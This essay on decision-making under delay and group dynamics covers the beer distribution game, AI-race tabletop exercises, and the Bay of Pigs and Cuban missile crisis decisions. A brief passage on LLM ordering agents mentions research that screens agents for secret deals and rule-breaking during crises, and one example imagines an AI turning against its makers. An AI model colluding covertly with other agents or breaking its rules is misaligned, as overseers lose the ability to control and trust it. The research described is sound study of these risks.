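Tanaland and Lohhausen were so complicated that it is hard to say which mistake caused a collapse. The Beer Distribution Game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for management students, is simple enough that researchers can trace a failure to a single cause. In the game, a retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. A different person runs each firm.

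After ordering, a firm waits at least four weeks for a delivery, or three if it is the factory, and longer if its supplier has run out. It pays $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1.00 for each case it owes a customer. The team tries to keep the total cost low, but its members aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers want. The only change during the game is in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there.

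John Sterman of MIT collected 48 games over four years. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in a journal in 1989) analyses the 11 games with reliable records, whose 44 players were students and business executives. Costs are totals for the whole game, which stopped after about 36 weeks.

| Average over 11 games | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
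| Highest weekly order (cases) | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Cost | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Sterman could not calculate the true optimum, so the benchmark is the best result that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the information the players had. A perfect player would have spent no more than that. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the average across all games was probably higher.

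An increase of four cases in customer orders became an increase of 28 at the factory. Researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow from one firm to the next. The firms first ran out of beer and ordered more and more. When the deliveries arrived, stocks rose far above what anyone needed, and orders collapsed.

### A rule that describes the players

Sterman proposed that each player starts from the orders they expect to receive and then adjusts for a shortage or surplus. In symbols, the player's order in week *t* is

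Oₜ = max(0, Eₜ + α(S′ − Sₜ − βPₜ))

Here Eₜ is the number of cases the player expects customers to order, Sₜ is the stock minus any unfilled orders, and Pₜ is the *supply line*, meaning beer the player has ordered but not yet received. The maximum is there because nobody can order a negative amount. The expectation follows

Eₜ = θLₜ₋₁ + (1 − θ)Eₜ₋₁

where Lₜ₋₁ is the number of cases customers actually ordered the week before. Sterman estimated the other four quantities for each player and used a computer to find the values that would have cost a team least.

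| Symbol | Meaning | Average player | Lowest-cost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How far the latest order changes the player's expectation | 0.36 | 0 |
| α | Share of the gap the player tries to close each week | 0.26 | 1 |
| β | Share of the supply line the player takes into account | 0.34 | 1 |
| S′ | Target for stock plus the counted part of the supply line | 17 | 28 (factory: 20) |

The rule accounts for 71% of the variation in a typical player's orders. The most important number is β, the share of the beer already on its way that a player counted. It averaged about a third. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds, and for nine the best estimate was that they counted none.

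Sterman compares this to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal every time the waiter passes. By the time the first plate arrives, the kitchen is preparing several more.

To see how the error works, suppose a firm knows its customers take eight cases a week. Its own orders arrive three weeks after it places them. The firm has no stock, wants 12 cases in stock, and has two earlier orders of eight cases each on the way. Two managers both try to close the whole gap at once (α = 1), but one ignores the supply line (β = 0, S′ = 12) and the other counts all of it (β = 1, S′ = 28).

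| Week | Stock, supply line ignored | Order | Stock, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

In week 1, both managers order eight cases to replace sales and 12 to fill the gap. In week 2 the shelves are still empty, so the first manager orders the missing 12 again, and once more in week 3. The second manager sees that the first 12 are still coming and orders only the usual eight. By week 6, the first manager has three times the stock they wanted. They stop ordering and are short again by week 12.

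Real players did much the same. The factory player in a team called Grizzly ignored the supply line and tried to close about two thirds of the gap each week. Orders peaked at 50 cases, and the factory later held 69 unwanted cases. The factory in another team, Suds, faced even larger swings in its distributor's orders, but its player counted the whole supply line, so the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's had.

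### Blaming the customers

After the game, Sterman asked players to draw the customers' orders. Most drew a wave that peaked at 12 to 40 cases a week and then fell to between 0 and 12. Some did not believe him when he showed them the flat line. They blamed their trouble on unpredictable customers, so they wanted better forecasts. But the first manager in the worked example had a perfect forecast and still ended up with three times too much beer.

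Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling every player how customer demand would vary. The bullwhip effect remained. In a second experiment, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes, players could also see the other firms' stocks, which reduced the swings but did not end them.

These results matter for planners because an AI can finish a task long before anyone can see its effects. If a measure takes three weeks to work, a planner who decides weekly makes three decisions before seeing the first result, and one who decides daily makes 21. Faster AI therefore gives planners more chances to order the same remedy again. Suppose the vaccine team expects to run short of doses and has the AI arrange extra production. The forecast shortage will look just as bad the next morning unless someone has added the new order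 to the forecast. Keeping a list of every measure in progress, with the date when its effects should appear, helps a planner in the same way as setting β to 1 in the game.

Delay also makes errors harder to catch. The Manhattan Project's leaders could recover from bad choices partly because they soon found out when a plant was faulty. In Tanaland, a bad policy seemed to succeed for years before its harmful effects appeared.

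### Are the players just beginners?

Results from students who have played for an hour may not predict how an experienced team would perform. Dörner's group tested this by giving several challenges to 15 students and 15 senior managers from large companies. The managers did better on every measure, though the researchers could not tell whether this was due to experience or talent.

Later experiments used CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) reports preliminary results from 150 Americans. People with more business experience did better. Business owners finished with the most money, followed by business students and then psychology students, but all three groups lost profits after taking over the company.

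Donovan and her colleagues also tried to improve results with training. They spent ten minutes teaching one class of business students the steps of a good decision and gave them three questions to ask themselves during play: what they had done well, what they could do better, and how they could use the steps more effectively. The trained class did better than an untrained one at fixing early problems and at responding when the market changed. Students who seldom reflected on their own thinking gained the most. But the researchers assigned the training by class rather than at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fewer than 70 students took part, and nobody tested whether the benefit carried over to a different task.

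Other attempts at training have been less successful. In one of Dörner's experiments, players who had learned about complex systems had a better vocabulary for discussing their failures but performed no better than untrained players. Repeated practice helped more. Dörner and Funke cite an experiment by other researchers in which training helped people learn about a system but not apply what they had learned. They add that performance in complex environments improves only with specific feedback.

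To correct their mistakes, people need more specific feedback than the final result. A beer-game player who sees a bill for $600 can blame the customers and make the same mistake next time. Sterman suggested estimating each manager's ordering rule and showing the manager where it goes wrong. A planning team could use its records of predicted and actual results in the same way.

Critics also point out that the tasks are artificial. Real managers have more time and information than beer-game players. Sterman thought the problem in a real economy was that no firm can see how much its competitors have ordered, rather than that managers forget their own orders. This fits American industrial production between 1947 and 1987, when output of raw materials varied around its trend by about 10%, compared with 6% for consumer goods. If several laboratories or governments were directing AI tasks at the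 same problem, each could know its own plans perfectly and still contribute to a collective overshoot.

### AI agents in the same game

Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of the four firms. The agents make some of the same mistakes as people. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents produced a clear bullwhip effect even under ideal conditions with known customer demand. Sharing information reduced the effect for most teams. The agents' orders varied much less than people's.

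AI agents also appear to make this mistake for the same reason people do. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that they fail to count the whole supply line. A planner who asked such an agent for a second opinion could therefore get the same mistake back with a fluent explanation.

An agent may also give different answers to the same question. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes agents whose decisions changed between runs even when customer demand and the state of the firms were identical. This is consistent with the finding that agents are steadier than people, since an agent's decisions could vary little within each game but differ from one game to the next. Planners who rely on an agent's advice should ask for it several times to see how much it varies.

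Letting agents negotiate with each other reduces the swings, and researchers have also capped spending to stop agents from ordering too much in a panic. *MANGO Arena* (2026) adds fixed rules, blocks and records every attempt to break them, and includes a message board that researchers screen for secret deals between the firms. This setup lets researchers study whether agents follow rules when a crisis gives them a reason not to.

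### Role-playing an AI race

No one can write an ordering rule for a race between governments to build advanced AI, so designers of role-play exercises have people act as presidents and company directors. A *facilitator*, who runs the session, decides what their moves lead to.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running exercises of this kind. Players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build AI that would transform the world. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and a version with firmer rules followed in 2019. Its three lead facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours in total.

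The facilitators saw several patterns recur. Racing made the simulated world less stable, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and avoiding catastrophe tended to require cooperation between rivals. These are the facilitators' impressions. They left it to separate work to evaluate what players had learned.

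The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of a race to superhuman AI. More than a hundred people also commented on drafts or ideas. The exercises may have exposed moves the writers had missed, but they are not independent evidence for the scenario, because people with similar views about AI designed both.

Starting assumptions can have a large effect on how a game turns out. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a player's account of these tabletop exercises, mentions one in which the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development. In another game, a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest for a time, because its developer had not released it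 to the public. A participant thought that China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal early on, so the game might have ended differently with another person playing China.

The research institute RAND has run hundreds of its "Day After" AGI games, which each cover a single crisis instead of a whole race. Each scenario combines an emergency for the United States with a sign that more powerful AI is on the way (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion.

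Girven, who works on the project, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders as players. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run on average. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players formed a simulated committee of the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response.

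RAND uses the sessions to find out what a government would need. After one exercise, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed closer monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, earlier warning of biological threats, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Most of these measures would help officials learn sooner what was happening. Earlier information would have helped the rulers of Tanaland only if they had asked the right questions.

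### The facilitator's part in the result

In the beer game, the same orders always produce the same costs, but the result of a role-play exercise depends on the facilitator's opinion. If the players in an AI race skip a safety test, for example, there is no formula for whether the AI then turns against its makers, so the facilitator decides, perhaps with the help of dice. If the facilitator thinks the chance is 70%, it will happen in about 30 of 43 games, and that count reflects the facilitator's estimate rather than new evidence.

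Time pressure adds to the problem. A player who had tried both an AI Futures exercise lasting more than six hours and a similar 90-minute game wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies. In both, the response depended on what the person running the game could improvise in the time available. Unusual plans are the hardest to judge on the spot, and a decisive outcome might well require one.

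The exercises give better evidence about the players than about the world. If many groups of experienced officials fail to ask who controls an AI, or propose an action that no agency has the power to carry out, that is a real finding whatever the facilitator believes. But the facilitator can still influence the players by choosing what to tell them and when to end a discussion.

Designers could measure part of this influence by having several facilitators judge the same move separately. If the facilitators disagreed about whether a treaty would hold, the ending of that game would be weak evidence about treaties. Designers could also give many groups the same starting position, as Sterman did with the beer game. This would show how much results vary between teams, but not whether the facilitators' idea of an AI race was correct.

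## The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

In a real crisis no facilitator has to invent the consequences, but each crisis happens only once. Two American decisions about Cuba allow a rare comparison, because largely the same people made them eighteen months apart. In April 1961, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved an invasion by Cuban exiles that collapsed within three days. In October 1962, they got the Soviet Union to remove nuclear missiles from the island without a war. The psychologist Irving Janis used the contrast to support his theory of *groupthink*, in which a close group's desire to agree overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. Records released since then complicate the accounts of both decisions.

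### How the invasion plan changed

President Eisenhower approved a covert programme against Fidel Castro's government in 1960, with a budget of $4.4 million. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2026) show that the cost had grown to $45 million by the time of the landing. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had moved from training small guerrilla teams to preparing a force of about 1,200 men. Kennedy inherited the project in January 1961.

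The CIA wanted the invaders to land near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the military side, gave the reasons in a report held by the National Archives. Castro could not use tanks or artillery in the mountains nearby, and an estimated 600 to 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting there. If the invaders lost the beach, they were to withdraw to the Escambray Mountains and continue the war.

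Kennedy thought the Trinidad landing would look too much like an American invasion, so the CIA looked for a quieter site. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, the CIA presented the Trinidad plan on 11 March and three alternatives just five days later, on 16 March. In between, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed a set of alternatives. They preferred the Bay of Pigs but thought none of the new plans was as feasible as Trinidad. Kennedy then asked for changes to make the landing look more like the work of guerrillas inside Cuba.

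The Bay of Pigs had an airstrip, but swamps surrounded it and the Escambray Mountains were about 80 miles away, so moving the landing there had taken away the invaders' escape route. Their American trainers discussed what to do after a defeat only with the exiles' senior officers, to avoid defeatist talk.

| What the plan needed | Reason for doubt before the landing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cubans would rise against Castro | The CIA had no evidence that large numbers could or would | No uprising |
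| The American role would stay secret | The press had reported the preparations, and Cuban agents had described the training base in Guatemala | The cover story failed before the landing |
| Exile pilots would destroy Castro's air force | Kennedy wanted the air attacks kept small | Surviving planes sank supply ships |
| Survivors could join the guerrillas | The mountains were now 80 miles away | Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200 men |
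| American forces would help in an emergency | Kennedy had publicly ruled this out | Kennedy refused to send them |

The CIA and President Kennedy had opposite expectations about whether American forces would intervene if the invasion faltered. Under an early plan, if no uprising followed the landing, the beachhead could house a provisional government and prepare the way for American military intervention. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later wrote in private notes that he had expected Kennedy to authorise whatever success required. Kennedy believed he had approved an operation that would succeed or fail without American troops.

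The air attacks were the last part of the plan to change. In the same early plan, knocking out Castro's planes before the ships approached was "crucial". Exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields on 15 April while posing as defectors from Castro's air force, but journalists soon realized the story was false. On the evening of 16 April, Kennedy cancelled the strikes planned for the next dawn. The landing depended partly on those strikes, but the planners' deadline for calling it off had passed at noon that day. Two senior CIA officials objected to the cancellation but declined an offer to argue their case to Kennedy by telephone.

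Hawkins wrote that the cancellation "doomed the operation". After his own six-month investigation, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, mainly blamed the agency's planning, staffing and intelligence. Both explanations could be true, but even with complete control of the air, the 1,200 men would have faced more than 200,000 soldiers and militia with no uprising to help them.

### Doubts that never came together

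Many people had seen weaknesses in the plan. At the CIA's first planning meeting, the head of its Western Hemisphere division said that only force would overthrow the government unless someone could eliminate Castro, his brother and Che Guevara together. In November 1960, CIA planners judged that the agency could not carry out a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men without the Defense Department. Four months later the agency was preparing to carry out a landing alone with fewer men. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion in early April. The White House aide Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in memos to Kennedy but said little in meetings.

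The planners checked whether each new version of the plan was less conspicuous, but they did not reconsider whether the force could still win. Kirkpatrick thought CIA officials should at some point have told the president, "Here are the facts. The operation should be halted."

The staff redesigned the landing within days, an impressive feat that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, praised at the time. An AI could redesign such a plan in minutes, leaving the planner even less time to notice what the old version had depended on. One precaution is to write beside each part of a plan which other parts rely on it. For example, "Land near Trinidad" would have carried the note "provides the escape route".

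### Sixty-four attempts to change a government

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke later compiled the kind of record that Kennedy lacked, covering 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. On the Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs podcast, she said that 25 of them, or 39%, succeeded and the other 39 failed. Most did not stay secret. With a 39% chance of success, a planner should go ahead only if the gain from success would be more than about 1.6 times the loss from failure.

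This figure is only a rough guide to the Bay of Pigs. As War on the Rocks notes, the count mixes very different methods, including assassination plots and coups. O'Rourke required at least three government documents for each case and thinks she probably missed some cases. She also counts an attempt as a success if the American-backed side took power, even if the new government later caused problems.

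The planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion relied on very few precedents. In 1954, the CIA had overthrown Guatemala's government with the help of about 150 exiles, and one official described the first plan for Cuba as "the Guatemalan scenario". The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the Trinidad plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general whose team had evaluated it later explained that they had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy would have understood this at once if they had given him a number.

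The failure also had worse consequences than the planners had expected. Guevara later thanked a White House aide for the invasion, which he said had helped the Cuban government consolidate its power. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025) explains that the invasion and repeated assassination plots gave Castro good reason to fear another attack, so he accepted a Soviet offer of nuclear missiles.

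### From an air strike to a blockade

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. He gathered advisers, later called the Executive Committee or ExComm. University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records that after the first meeting, the Pentagon studied a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department studied how to act without losing the support of allies.

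| Option | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The missiles hardly changed the overall nuclear balance | Kennedy had publicly warned against them in September |
| Negotiate only | Low immediate risk of war | The Soviets could finish the sites meanwhile |
| Blockade | It gave Soviet leaders time to back down | It would not remove the missiles already there |
| Air strike | It was quick and would come as a surprise | It would miss some missiles and kill Soviet troops |
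| Air strike and invasion | It would remove the missiles and perhaps Castro | It could start a much larger war |

Late on 18 October, the third day, the president dictated a note saying that the group had shifted from a strike towards a blockade, but the agreement broke down overnight. The note is included in *John F. Kennedy*, an edition of the White House recordings.

Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* contains a lawyer's minutes of the next day's discussion. Bundy, who had slept badly, now favoured a strike. So did the Treasury secretary, the CIA's new director, a former secretary of state and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Taylor argued that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike, because the missiles would be ready to fire within days. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the president's brother, Attorney General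 Robert Kennedy, preferred a blockade.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed dividing the advisers into two groups to prepare the rival plans in full. They worked separately from about one o'clock until four, then met to criticise each other's work. The blockade plan took two hours and went through several changes, while the strike plan got little more than half an hour, so the comparison was uneven. But during the afternoon McNamara and others began to say that the air force could still attack if a blockade failed, which turned Taylor's either-or choice into a sequence with the less violent step first.

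Kennedy heard the cases for a strike and for a blockade on 20 October. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* list sixteen missiles that crews could fire about eighteen hours after a decision to do so. McNamara warned that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, leaving at least five of the sixteen. He expected it to kill several thousand Soviet personnel and probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike. He reasoned that within a day or two of the blockade they would know whether work on the missile sites had stopped, and could better decide what to do next.

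During the missile crisis, unlike in April 1961, opponents of a plan had time to develop an alternative, and lawyers and specialists on the Soviet Union could question the military. The legal adviser who took the minutes asked who would govern Cuba after a strike, the kind of question nobody had pressed far enough before the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy was away campaigning on 19 October, which could have freed the others from his influence, but Bundy and Robert Kennedy both told the meeting that they had spoken to him that morning.

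### The private trade

Some advisers expected from the start that the United States would have to give something up. On 19 October McNamara mentioned the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and the next day Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged a trade. Kennedy was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey, but only later.

On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning, Moscow publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed this trade because they feared losing the trust of their allies. Kennedy saw that invading Cuba would be very hard to justify after such an offer. That evening, his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months. The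 US Air Force dismantled them in April 1963. Its leaders knew nothing of the agreement, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

Kennedy also hid the trade from his predecessors. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* describes his telephone calls to three former presidents, including one in which he told Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand over Turkey. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts how Kennedy let Stevenson take public criticism for having proposed such a trade. For decades, officials who studied the crisis could easily conclude that firmness alone had worked. If planners conceal a concession, people who later use their success as a model will copy the strategy without the concession.

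### What the planners did not know

At the meeting on 20 October, McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, when there were about 40,000. The CIA's director admitted that he did not know whether nuclear warheads had arrived. The warheads had been there since 4 October and stayed until 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), and American intelligence never detected them.

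About a hundred of the weapons were tactical, meant for battlefields rather than cities. American leaders knew almost nothing about them. Glaeser describes plans to land more than 90,000 American soldiers after nearly a week of bombing. Some of the tactical weapons would probably have survived the bombing, and Glaeser has little doubt that Soviet troops would have fired them. McNamara said thirty years later that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons.

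Most of the advisers who wanted a strike were therefore recommending something far more dangerous than they knew. Those who preferred a blockade did not know about the tactical weapons either, but they worried about losing control after a strike. Their option was safer partly because it depended less on complete intelligence.

The blockade also had hidden dangers. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, to the surface. The navy had been dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but Glaeser thinks it very unlikely that the crew ever received it.

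The National Security Archive (2022) published an account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59. When the submarine surfaced that night, American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another Soviet submarine, later said that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

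This evidence is weaker than popular retellings suggest. Arkhipov never mentioned his own part or said that Savitsky had asked for the nuclear weapon, and the men who did make these claims had not witnessed the exchange. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the story "contradictory oral history" and agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from the incident was "exceedingly small". Even so, none of the people who chose the blockade had planned for the possibility that a frightened captain might have a nuclear torpedo.

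### Judgment and luck

Kennedy put the odds of the missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds*. If the chance was one in three, a government that handled three such crises equally well would have about a 30% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them.

Soviet records suggest that the risk may have been lower. *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Haas, 2023) quotes Radchenko and fellow historian Vladislav Zubok on a Kremlin meeting during the night of 22–23 October, which ended with an order to the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission. Radchenko thinks the commander probably had no authority to use one without permission before then either. The evidence that he did is an unsigned draft that Moscow never sent. Khrushchev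 was also horrified when Castro hinted at a nuclear attack on the United States.

Moscow could not be sure that its forces in Cuba would obey orders. The Soviet commander there had told them not to act without his explicit confirmation. On 27 October, when he was ill and his deputies could not reach him, they ordered an American U-2 shot down without it. Several of Kennedy's advisers thought Moscow had escalated deliberately and wanted to bomb the missile battery. Kennedy showed good judgment in deciding not to retaliate, which kept the deputies' mistake from starting a larger fight.

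Kennedy might have invaded if Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles. Glaeser thinks this was more likely than not, because an invasion was the next step in the plan and American voters expected toughness towards communists. But Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared an alternative, in which the United Nations would publicly propose the missile trade. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have used it.

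Much of the danger came from poor judgment in Khrushchev's planning. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* introduces Soviet military files released in 2022, which describe equipment rusting in a tropical climate nobody had prepared for. According to Radchenko and Zubok's article, reprinted as Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*, a Soviet marshal had reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. An officer who flew over the sites saw that there were too few trees, but the news never reached Khrushchev. When a military adviser began to warn Khrushchev that U-2s would find the missiles, the defence minister kicked the adviser under the table.

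The peaceful ending of the Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence that Kennedy's process was careful than it appears. Suppose a careful process avoids war in 90% of such crises and a careless one in 60%. If both were equally likely beforehand, one peaceful ending raises the chance that the process was careful only from 50% to 60%. The decisions themselves are better evidence, such as Kennedy's choice of a first step that left time to learn more.

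### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis rejected the idea that Kennedy's advisers were stupid, since they included some of the most able people in American government. He thought the danger of groupthink begins when a group is close and its members value belonging to it. The danger grows if the group is cut off from outside opinion, its members have similar backgrounds, its leader promotes a favourite option and it has no orderly way to compare alternatives. Stress increases the danger further.

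Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, trusts in its own morality and explains away warnings. It regards its opponents as weak or foolish. Members keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and press anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome views. Janis used Schlesinger's silence in meetings as his example of self-censorship. Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard when he told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and it was time to stop arguing.

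To prevent groupthink, Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own views at first and ask every member to voice criticisms. Separate groups should work on the same problem, outside experts should attend, and someone should argue against the majority. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to air remaining doubts. Kennedy's advisers did several of these things in October 1962, which helps explain why Janis treated the crisis as a model.

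### Testing the link between process and outcome

Janis knew how each of his cases had ended, which could have led him to judge the decision process more harshly when the outcome was bad. Herek, Janis and Huth tested the link between process and outcome more systematically in *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987). They examined presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven signs of a defective process, such as considering few alternatives or making no plans for setbacks. Outside experts rated the outcomes. Decisions with more of these signs tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

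Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the sources were incomplete even for the missile crisis, the best-documented case. New evidence cast doubt on the study's conclusions and on its standards for a good process. That same year, Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, admitted that he had cut its clear account of the Turkish missile trade. With such a gap in the record of the missile crisis, researchers could hardly be confident about the other eighteen cases.

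Tetlock and four colleagues tested the theory's individual parts in 1992, using historians' accounts of ten decisions. Their findings largely agreed with Janis about which groups had suffered from groupthink. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms, but closeness among members and outside threats did not. This weakened the idea that group loyalty explains groupthink and strengthened the case for paying attention to how the leader runs meetings.

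In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) found a similar result in 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded each process from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts judged the outcomes. The situation, including stress and time pressure, mattered very little. The group's structure and handling of information were both related to how well the decision served national interests and how much conflict followed. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers every American case in a large database of crises. It finds that advisory structure, leaders' traits and politics influenced how violently the United States acted, even after allowing for differences in power.

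Historians usually know how a decision turned out when they write about it, which weakens all of these studies. They may search for ignored warnings after a failure, even though the same debate might have looked thorough if the decision had succeeded. A competent government may also both hold better meetings and carry out its decisions better. The link between a good decision process and a good outcome is plausible and fairly consistent, but nobody has measured how much a better process improves the odds of success.

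Laboratory experiments avoid hindsight, but they use small groups with little at stake. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* discusses why there had been so few, given the theory's fame. Matie Flowers found in 1977 that groups whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, while the closeness of the group made no difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups with directive leaders considered fewer alternatives, and that members of close groups held back less information than members of looser ones. Experimental support is thus stronger for the effect of the leader's behaviour than for the effect of group loyalty, which is central to Janis's theory.

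### Was the Bay of Pigs a political choice?

The organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision in 1998, using declassified documents and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics and understated the role of politics. Kennedy had promised in his campaign to be tough on Cuba. If he cancelled the invasion, the exiles and the opposition could say that he had abandoned a plan approved by Eisenhower. If he openly used American forces, he would anger other governments and risk a Soviet response. A small landing that the United States could deny seemed to avoid both problems.

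This explains the move from Trinidad better than groupthink does. Kennedy repeatedly challenged the plan for being too visible, and each change that made it more secret also made military failure more likely. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another alternative to groupthink, a "runaway norm", in which members of a group compete to go further in the direction the group already favours.

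Political pressure cannot fully explain the difference between the two decisions, because it was just as strong in October 1962. On the eve of the blockade, the Kennedy brothers agreed that doing nothing would have led to the president's impeachment. But this time, unlike before the Bay of Pigs, the president heard several well-informed people defend different options. He also had clear photographs, several days to think and the memory of a recent failure.

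The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If a planner overlooks a risk because nobody mentions it, a devil's advocate may help. A planner who knows the risk but fears the political cost of stopping needs a way to stop without disgrace, such as conditions for cancellation that everyone accepted in advance. The Bay of Pigs planners had a deadline for cancelling, but no test that the plan had to pass by then.

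### Remedies and their cost in time

Structured disagreement has the most experimental support. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students analyse a company's problem. Groups that argued from opposing plans, or had some members attack a proposal, made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, although their members enjoyed the work less. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who truly disagrees stimulates more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A planning team should therefore include some members who doubt the plan, rather than assign a supporter to attack it.

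| Remedy | Evidence | Approximate cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Leader speaks last | Experiments on leadership by Flowers and Leana | A few minutes |
| Groups develop and criticise rival plans | Schweiger's experiment and the missile crisis | Six hours on 19 October 1962 |
| A devil's advocate attacks the plan | Schweiger's experiment, though Nemeth found sincere dissent better | An hour or two |
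| Outsiders question the plan | Mostly case studies | Hours or days, including briefing |
| The group meets again before acting | Mostly case studies | At least a night |

The last remedy can also undo a good decision. On 19 October, Bundy's second thoughts nearly turned the group back towards an air strike. His doubts did some good only because Rusk responded by having both plans worked out in detail.

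Speaking last takes a leader almost no time or effort, so a planner can do it every time. At the pace of October 1962, preparing rival plans would take about six hours per judgment. All twenty judgments in the vaccine programme would take about 120 hours, or three working weeks, which is feasible in nine months. But if an AI finished each task in an hour, deciding what to do next would take six times as long as the task itself. A planner could reserve the full procedure for irreversible steps. Three of those would take about eighteen hours, which is feasible if the crisis allows hours rather than minutes.

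## The Soviet missile warning of 1983 and Britain's Covid decisions of March 2020

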